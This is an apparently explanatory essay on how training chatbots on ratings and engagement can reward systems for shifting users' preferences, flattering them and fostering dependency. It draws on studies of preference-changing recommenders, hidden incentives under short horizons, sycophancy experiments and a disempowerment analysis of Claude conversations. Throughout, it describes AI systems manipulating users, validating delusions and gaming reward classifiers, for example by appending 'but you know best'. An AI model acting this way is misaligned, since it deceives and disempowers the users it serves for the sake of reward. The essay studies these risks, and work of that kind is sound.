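If persuading her took 20 periods, the system would need a horizon of more than 40 periods. If finished code earned only 1.1, even one period of persuasion would need a horizon of more than 11. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and no fixed end, persuading her is worth $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and explaining is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so persuasion gives the higher return when $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

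### Can conversation change what people want?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people described a recent emotional experience in a five-minute text chat with a randomly assigned partner, either another participant or an AI. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of that gap came from the human conversations, which lowered the share preferring an AI by about 17 points, from about 62% beforehand. The AI conversations raised it by about two points, from about 68%.

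Their month-long study with OpenAI is better evidence of a chatbot's own effect. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who said they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics, and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could talk about anything. It barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics (20.2% to 19.0%). These are stated preferences, and the researchers did not observe whom participants then turned to.

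Conversations can also change people's opinions and values when nobody has told the model to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a model about feminism, and their opinions became more favourable even when the model had no side to argue. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), models helped people think through a dilemma without recommending anything. Participants' values still shifted towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

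A preference change that fades is less of a worry, because the system has to keep giving up reward to renew it. If the student's new taste lasted only one period, the assistant's reward would alternate between 0 and 2, for an average of 1, which is no better than explaining.

One could also object that people in these studies learned something about the AI without changing their tastes. After talking to the AI, Shi and colleagues' participants rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, but their underlying wish for a kind listener may not have changed. The reward goes up either way, so this doesn't affect the argument, but it matters a good deal to whether the influence is objectionable.

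### Which preferences the reward counts

Users react according to the preferences they have at the time. A heart that the student sends in June reflects her taste in June, not what she wanted in March. A reward model trained in March and never updated would still favour explanations, which gives some protection against the drift. But developers such as Meta retrain their reward models regularly, and each retraining brings in the newer tastes.

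A system can change users' preferences without making them more satisfied. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a Llama model to be more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion and personal interest. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions ended the month about 6 points higher in their intention to seek AI companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

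So these users wanted more of something they were enjoying less. Training on ratings would have given the relationship-seeking style a shrinking advantage, while training on return visits might have given it a growing one. The argument should instead conclude that training favours users from whom the reward is easier to obtain. Whether they are also easier to satisfy depends on the signal.

### One conversation, two scores

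The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning has no place for any of this, because a Markov decision process (MDP), the formal model of states, actions and rewards, has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP:

$$M=\langle \mathcal{S},\Theta,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},R_\theta\rangle$$

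As before, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, including their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge what happens. $R_\theta$ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state $\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the conversation.

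The student has two possible cognitive states, wanting explanations and wanting code. Suppose explanations are worth 0 to her once she wants code. Ten explanations then score 10 by her earlier taste and 0 by her later one. One period of persuasion followed by nine of code scores 0 by the earlier taste and 18 by the later one. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Describing the student in more detail would not settle which score should count.

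Their example is a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. The first one subtracts 100 points from the system's total because Bob dislikes it, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later one adds 100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

They define a system as influencing a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have under a policy of doing nothing. They then prove a general version of the arithmetic above for problems with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the best long-run average reward the system can earn is higher after the change than without it, maximising satisfaction as it arises will favour the change whenever the horizon is long enough. For the student, the average is 2 after the change and 1 without it.

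### Eight candidate objectives

A different objective might avoid the problem if it lies in what the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column shows how each applies to the student over ten periods, assuming that her taste would stay the same without the assistant.

| Objective | How it scores each period | Best policy for the student | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
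| Real-time reward | By her taste in that period | Change her taste | Favours any change that pays off later |
| Final reward | By her taste at the end | Change her taste | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | By her taste at the start | Explain | Can lock in the first taste, even a harmful one |
| Natural shifts reward | By the taste she would have had without the system | Explain | Gives no credit for improvements only the system could bring |
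| Constrained real-time reward | By her current taste, but her tastes must develop as they would have without the system | Explain | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | By her current taste, one period at a time | Explain | Permits changes that pay off at once, and cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that somebody has declared correct | Depends on which taste | Somebody has to decide |
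| ParetoUD | By every taste she could have, with doing nothing as the minimum | Any mix of explanations and code | Often permits only doing nothing |

Final reward constrains the system least. An assistant could supply nine periods of code that the student didn't want, persuade her in the tenth, and still score 18. A single rating at the end of a conversation approximates this objective. Adding up users' reactions turn by turn approximates real-time reward, which Carroll and colleagues associate with recommender systems. Training on user feedback therefore tends to resemble the two objectives that favor changing the student's taste.

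Initial reward can harm users even though it gives the system nothing to gain from changing their tastes. A therapy chatbot trained on what a client endorses at the start could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. A system trained on initial reward can also cause preference changes that the reward does not account for. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant gets him writing, and he finds that he hates the life. The assistant should still keep him writing, according to his initial preferences.

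ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, it discards any that scores lower than another on one reward function and no higher on the rest. In the student's case, this rules out the wasted period of persuasion. But suppose each version of her dislikes what the other wants, so that an unwanted answer has a reward of −3 instead of 0. Every combination of explanations and code then leaves one version of her worse off than silence would, so the assistant can't help her at all.

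These failures come from small invented cases, which prove that each objective can go wrong but not that it usually will. It is unknown how often people's earlier and later preferences conflict this sharply. Carroll and colleagues themselves point out that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

### Short horizons as a safeguard

The third premise looks the most doubtful for chatbots. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) shows that standard Q-learning, which counts future rewards, can learn to change simulated users' tastes in media. Language-model training usually scores one response at a time, so it doesn't reward a response for changing a user's tastes in ways that raise later rewards. With a horizon of one period, the student's assistant always explains, since it gets a reward of 1 for explaining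 and 0 for persuading.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this protection holds in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as its users' interests. They define an incentive as present if causing the shift would improve performance, and as hidden if the algorithm still doesn't learn to cause it. A short horizon is one way to hide the incentive.

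The test is a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and learners trained with ordinary algorithms almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well, so they were copied more often. With large populations, cooperation often became common, even though each learner was still trained only on the current round.

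Product tests also select among versions of a system. Meta trained each of its characters' responses separately, but it judged whole versions by how often people came back over seven days. A version that made people want more AI company within that week could win the test even if no response had been rewarded for doing so. This selection is weak, though, because Meta tested few versions and most of what makes a version win is probably unrelated to changes in users' preferences.

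Short horizons can fail without selection too. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round, so high rewards tend to arrive while it is cooperating, and the algorithm credits the current action for a reward the previous one earned. Training on a chatbot's logs could go wrong in the same way. If the assistant's habits have already led many students to prefer finished code, the logs will show those habits alongside satisfied users.

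Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner invests in a change, the next learner gets the benefit. A chatbot developer would regularly reassign users among the competing versions. Context swapping worked well in the game but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training still produced larger changes in users' interests.

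Other changes bring immediate reward, and in those cases a short horizon makes things worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes readers lose trust in the site later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbot poses a similar problem, since a comparison after one conversation would have measured its appeal at its highest.

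*MONA* (2025) tries to keep the benefits of both. The system optimises only the immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. A tutor trained this way could ask a hard question today because the overseer expects it to help the student later, but would have no incentive to pursue a plan the overseer doesn't understand. The system can still exploit errors in a single reward, and the safeguard depends on how well the overseer predicts later effects. If the overseer were the user whose tastes were changing, the safeguard would offer little protection.

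### Penalising the change

Developers could also measure how much the system shifts users' preferences and subtract that from the reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users choose from lists of items, and their tastes move towards what they expect to be offered. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so the recommender gets more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

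The researchers first trained a model on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices each, to predict how tastes would develop under a recommender that nobody had yet released. They then needed a standard for harmless change, and used two. One was the user's initial taste, and the other was the taste the user would have developed from random recommendations, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised systems maximised engagement by current tastes plus the value of the same items by both standards. These are the results when training and scoring used the simulated users' true behaviour:

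| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but from items its users would originally have given a slightly negative value. The short-horizon system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely corrected the long-horizon system but reduced its engagement by 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, though a company might disagree. The penalized system's gains in the last two columns are less surprising, since it trained on those quantities.

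Using the predictive model in place of the true users produced a penalised system that was nearly as good. But the model overestimated the unpenalised system's value by users' initial tastes, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. Carroll and colleagues say that they built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real users may be harder to influence.

Let $\nu$ be the weight on the student's original taste. Over ten periods, explaining scores $10+10\nu$ and changing her taste scores 18, so explaining scores higher when $\nu$ is above 0.8. When $\nu$ is 1, explaining scores higher over any number of periods.

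The penalty is harder to define for a chatbot. Random film recommendations can help estimate how users would have changed on their own, but random replies would be nonsense, so developers would need another method. They could keep a random group of users on an old version, or survey people who don't use the product. Both methods would estimate the average shift across users, but not how much the assistant had changed this particular student.

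### A tutor also changes tastes

The same penalty would stop a good tutor. Suppose a student wants finished code to hand in. The tutor spends one period getting her interested in how it works, and after that she values explanations at 2. The numbers are the same as before, and the tutoring is worth 0 by her original preferences, yet most people would call it a success. A rule that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish this tutoring from objectionable influence with the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise observe that changing the story behind the numbers can make objectionable influence welcome.

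Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and propose letting a system change people within limits. One limit, inner coherence, restricts conflict among a person's momentary wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person would not reject the course of events in hindsight.

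The original example exposes a gap in both limits. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so a student who has come to love finished code will endorse having been talked into it. Her preferences may also be coherent, because she has given up the ambition that conflicted with her wants. The paper adds bounds on manipulation, which would have to provide most of the protection in this case. It presents the framework as a sketch and does not test it.

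It seems more promising to ask how a preference changed than where it ended up. Krueger and colleagues note that nobody should want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The tutor can tell the student exactly what the lesson is for, and the lesson will still work. An assistant that discourages her because finished code earns better ratings would weaken the effect by disclosing that reason. People also choose a tutor because they want to change, but hardly anyone opens a programming assistant for that reason.

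A request made in advance doesn't always settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Whether the assistant orders the burger or refuses, it overrules one of her requests. But it can at least remind her of the earlier request and let her decide. That is very different from spending the months between the two requests soothing her worries about her health.

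### Evidence from chatbots in use

None of this work follows the whole loop in a deployed chatbot, from a change in users' preferences to a new version that gets more reward because of it. Shi and Kirk's groups studied real people talking to models that did not change, and so tested only the first premise. The demonstrations that training can discover such a change come from toy games and simulated recommender systems, and the analysis of the eight objectives is theoretical. Later experiments in which language models learn to manipulate users also use simulated people.

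The closest thing to field evidence is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025), which looked for a feedback loop in a year of WildChat logs from 167,062 users. The researchers measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion, and checked whether its trend changed when the service switched to a newer GPT model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures of variety but significant on only two.

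Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new model may attract different uses. Less variety in what people write about also doesn't necessarily mean that their tastes have become easier to satisfy.

Their theoretical model concerns beliefs, but the mechanism could apply to preferences as well. A chatbot learns from its users' views and repeats them, and each user takes the repetition as independent confirmation. If one model and $N-1$ users exchange views, with the model giving each user's view a weight $\lambda_1$ and each user giving the model's a weight $\lambda_2$, the group becomes confident in a false belief whenever

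$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. This assumes that the weight on each user does not shrink as the number of users grows. If the model instead averages its users' views, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2>1$, so users would have to trust the chatbot's view more than their own.

A company with a popular chatbot could test for the loop by keeping one random group of users on a fixed model for several months while another group receives every update. At the start and the end, it would ask both groups to choose between the same pairs of responses. If the updates only improved the product, the two groups should make similar choices at the end. If the second group had moved towards the kind of response that the updates made common, some of the rise in its ratings would come from changes in users'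 preferences rather than better answers.

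## Satisfaction and the user's interests

Even if a chatbot doesn't change its users' preferences, the responses they rate highly may not be the ones that benefit them. Hearts, thumbs-up and return visits record what users did or how they felt at the time. They don't show whether users would still approve after thinking it over, or whether the response helped them.

### Four things a reward might measure

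Engagement is how much and how often someone uses the system, and satisfaction is how pleased they are with it at the time. A considered preference is what they want after thinking it over, with the information they have. Their interests are what is good for them over time, including by their own later, informed judgment. That judgment needs to be informed because people can think carefully and still start from false information.

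Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister and talks to a chatbot about it. Any two of the four can come apart:

| What comes apart | Case |
|---|---|
| Engagement and satisfaction | He spends an hour trying to get a letter to her that doesn't sound like a lawyer's, and gives up annoyed |
| Engagement and considered preference | He means to stop at eleven, goes over the quarrel until one, and wishes the next morning that he hadn't |
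| Engagement and interests | The chatbot suggests phoning her, they make up, and he doesn't open the app for a month |
| Satisfaction and considered preference | He has asked the chatbot to challenge him, and it annoys him when it does, but on reflection he wants it to carry on |
| Satisfaction and interests | The chatbot tells him he did nothing wrong, so he is pleased, never apologises and loses touch with her |
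| Considered preference and interests | After weeks of thought he cuts her off for taking their mother's money, which she never took |

Product logs capture engagement and, less reliably, satisfaction. A developer can learn a user's considered preference only by asking them later. The last case is the hardest to detect because the man would give the chatbot a good review both at the time and a year later.

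### How more use can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, formally model how engagement and considered preference can differ. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from watching the guest eat whether to refill the bowl because the guest likes chips, or move it because the guest would rather stop.

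Kleinberg and colleagues model a social media user who looks at one item after another, but an item could equally be a chatbot's reply. The model splits the user into two decision-makers, one impulsive and one deliberate. With probability $p$, which they call the content's moreishness, an item tempts the impulsive one enough that the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the deliberate one decides whether to stay. While still interested, it gets an average value of $v$ from each item and gives up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it remains interested with probability $q$.

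The user's interest lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $v-W$. After that the user has had enough but may not manage to leave. Impulse adds another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs $W$. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

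If the net value would be negative, the considered self foresees this and never opens the app, so both quantities are zero.

Let $W=1$, $v=2$ and $q=0.8$ for the man with the quarrel. He wants five replies on average, and they are worth 5 to him in total.

| Moreishness $p$ | Replies per session | Net value to him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Just under 5/6 | Almost 10 | Almost 0 |
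| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

If a developer raised $p$ step by step, sessions would double in length before the man suddenly quit. The developer could instead improve the replies so that the man's interest lasted longer. With $q=0.875$ and $p=0$, he also reads eight replies, but they are worth 8 to him instead of 2. An A/B test that measured only session length would rate the two changes equally.

More tempting replies are not always worse for the user. If the replies also become more valuable as they become more tempting, with $v=2+p$, the net value rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when $p$ is 0.55 and he reads about six replies. Session length keeps growing until $p$ reaches about 0.9, where he reads 14 or 15 replies and the net value has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only up to the peak.

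The developer in this model wants only to make users happy, so the failure comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference. Return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions, because the considered self decides whether to open the app. But the man returns whether a session is worth 5 or 1, so retention shows only that the value is above zero. If he opens the app out of habit, the value may be zero or negative.

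Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the user's considered preferences are his real ones. In the model, every reply the man reads after he has had enough is worthless to him, even if he enjoys it. One could reasonably argue that the part of him that makes plans is not the only part that counts.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, were losing touch with the facts or with their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, a resident must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest.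 An AI could convince the resident that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

A transcript seldom shows what someone really values or what they did next, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A doctor has this potential with every patient, but causes harm only by misusing it or making a mistake.

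| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

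Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for reality distortion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two types was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software development.

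In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Classification errors could instead make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points rated severe. They report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on severe cases.

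To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, across all three types and across subject areas. Conversations in which the user had adopted a false belief also scored above average. Those in which users had acted or judged against their own values scored well below average, partly because the classifier often identified them by the user's expressions of regret.

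These ratings do not show that disempowering answers caused the approval. People who come to a chatbot for agreement may rate it highly whatever it tells them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer. The data also include only people who chose to rate. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations during 2025, and changes in Claude are only one possible reason. Users may have become more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about plain errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

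### Does a reward model share the users' taste?

Developers rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Typically, a user might ask the AI to confirm a claim or make a decision for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each conversation, and the reward model picked the best from a varying number of them, since picking from more responses optimises the reward more strongly.

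The share of disempowering responses barely changed as the number grew. The reward model showed none of the strong preference for these responses that the thumbs data suggest, but it did not disfavor them either. As in the BlenderBot test, extended training on the same reward could have a larger effect.

The test also relies on a language model to classify responses as disempowering or not. The researchers found that this model sometimes labelled the same advice differently because one version included a phrase such as "but you know best". If developers used those labels for training, a dialogue model could score well by adding the phrase to every response, which would do little for a user who takes the advice regardless.

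### Agreement in experiments

Hall and Hart held the users constant and varied the chatbot in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026), each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

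People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in greater depth. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on all these measures.

Given this result, rewarding ratings or return visits would favour the validating chatbot, while rewarding long user messages, as Pang and colleagues tried with BlenderBot, would favour the challenging one. It is less clear which chatbot served the participants better. Longer replies may mean that people were reconsidering, or just that they were defending themselves. Lee points out that Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and that each person had only one conversation.

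In a 2026 article in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophancy, or agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, affects quarrels. The technology news site The Decoder describes one of the article's cases, in which someone asks whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that people should take their rubbish home if there are no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park. Even the least sycophantic model in the study validated people's behaviour far more often than humans did.

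In the experiments with people, a single sycophantic response made participants less willing to apologise. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work, in which sycophantic models reduced people's willingness to repair real conflicts.

Strangers on a forum are probably harsher than a friend would be, so the human answers set a strict standard. Being less willing to apologise is a loss only when an apology is due. But a chatbot that tells almost everyone they are in the right must often be wrong, since the man's sister could describe the same quarrel and get the same reassurance.

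People do act on such advice. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 18% (about 80 people) said they had followed its advice on a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show how their decisions turned out.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a relationship-seeking Llama lost much of its lead in appeal but left people more inclined to seek AI companionship, also measured attachment and wellbeing. To vary how strongly the model sought a relationship, the researchers trained a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to this behaviour. They then added a multiple of the vector as the model wrote:

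$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The five doses ranged from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it warm enough to claim experiences of its own. A dose of 0 left Llama unchanged. A preliminary test with 297 people confirmed that the behaviour increased steadily with the dose and that the text stayed coherent. Written instructions would have been less precise, and participants could have talked the model out of following them.

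The main trial had 2,028 participants, whose conversations lasted five to ten minutes. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the dose, the subject (personal and emotional topics or UK politics) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to the trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence.

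The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the reserved ones in the month-long trial. Differences are in points out of 100 unless marked as standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
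| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 | The benefit faded |
| Emotional health at the end | 0.00 SD | – |
| Social health at the end | +0.04 SD (not significant) | – |

About half of the narrowing in the first row occurred because people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less, and the other half because they came to like the reserved ones more. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated the relationship-seeking versions' lasting advantage nearly threefold.

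The researchers treat sadness at the end of a conversation as a measure of wanting, as distinct from liking. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot instead of a reserved one. For people who used the relationship-seeking version and also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one in 11, compared with people who did neither. "Dependency" may be too strong a word, because sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose a companion they had talked to every day. Also, the largest group of participants (45%) both liked and wanted the chatbot more over time.

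The wellbeing results give little support to either side of the argument about AI companions. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects in either direction. People rated the relationship-seeking style more highly even though it left them no better off, and the trial did not show that it harmed them. Harm to a few vulnerable people might still not show up in an average over the general population.

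Subject matter had a slightly larger effect. People who discussed emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. The politics group finished with better emotional health than people who had talked to the model only once, while the emotional group finished about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations mostly failed to provide a benefit, rather than doing direct harm.

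People rated the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and most wanted future AI companionship at a warmth dose of 0.5, and all three measures were lower at 1. Training on ratings would therefore tend to stop at moderate warmth, but that is also the level at which people became most attached. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28.

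### Whose judgment should count?

One could object that the developer has no business deciding what is good for the user. A man who has had a terrible day may want somebody to take his side, and he may know that this is all the chatbot is doing. Training the chatbot to argue with him for his own good would be paternalistic, because it would override his choice. The developer has no special insight into how he should live, and it would be imposing one view of a good life on millions of people.

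As Lee observes, contradicting someone who needs consolation can be cruel even when it is accurate, and a chatbot that always disagrees is as useless as one that always agrees. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself. People who rely on satellite navigation lose the ability to steer by the stars and are no worse off. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering that user, even when the aim is to help. By that standard, a chatbot trained to improve people could disempower them, which its training was meant to prevent.

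Taking away the comfort a chatbot provides can also leave people without support. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 adults in the US who used chatbots every week for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries. Many had turned to chatbots because therapy cost too much or because they did not want to burden their friends. They valued being able to talk without being judged. Some also knew that they were becoming dependent, or that the chatbot always took their side, but kept using it. One participant said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through".

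That remark also complicates the objection, because these people chose a chatbot over nothing, which is weak evidence that they approve of how it behaves. Vecchione and colleagues call this constrained choice and hold companies responsible for designs that deepen reliance. The study had 18 participants, all regular users, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

The charge of paternalism is much weaker against a developer who only declines to maximise approval. Every chatbot has some default behaviour, and the default in Hall and Hart's experiment validated people who had not asked for validation. A chatbot can also comfort the man, mention how his sister might see things and leave the decision to him. The quarrel affects her as well, so refusing to tell him that he is blameless may be for her sake. In that case it is no more paternalistic than telling someone to take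 their rubbish home for the sake of other people in the park.

Most replies to the objection agree that the user's own judgment should decide, then ask which of the user's judgments should count. Users can give a thumbs-up in a second, before they have seen any consequences. A developer could instead ask them in advance what kind of replies they want. Lee proposes letting users set how much the chatbot challenges them, with less agreement by default when they want counselling or face a major decision. The man could then ask for comfort on the day of the quarrel and criticism the day after. But people who would benefit from criticism may never ask for it, since Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the chatbot that gave it. An earlier request can also conflict with a later one, as with the woman in Carroll and colleagues' example who wanted her assistant to refuse her a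 burger.

Asking users about a response later catches some of what a thumbs-up misses. Sharma and colleagues found that some Claude users had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and often regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A user might give such a message a thumbs-up when reading the draft and disown it a week later, and the later answer is the better guide to what they wanted.

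Users' later judgments are also imperfect. Users can blame the advice for bad luck, so the man may regret a good apology because his sister hung up on him. The system may also have shaped the judgment, as it shaped the approval of the student who came to love finished code. People who have stopped using the chatbot are less likely to answer the survey, and they may have the most to regret.

False beliefs are the most serious problem. Most of the Claude users who adopted one kept believing it, even though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. If a developer had surveyed them a month later, many would presumably have said that the chatbot had helped them see the truth, and training on those answers would reward the distortion a second time.

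The natural remedy is to count only informed judgment, but this requires somebody to find the relevant facts and get the user to accept them. The man would withdraw his approval of the advice to cut off his sister if he learned that she never took the money. In the persecution stories that Claude validated, however, users treated every new piece of evidence as further confirmation, so correcting one claim would probably not have changed their minds.

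Developers could estimate what the user would think if he knew the facts, instead of asking him, but that comes close to the paternalism the reply was meant to avoid. The estimate is safest when someone can check the facts, such as whether money left their mother's account. Whether he should forgive his sister if she took it is a different kind of question, and a developer who claimed to know his informed answer would mostly be giving its own.

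## Feedback gaming: from flattery to targeted manipulation

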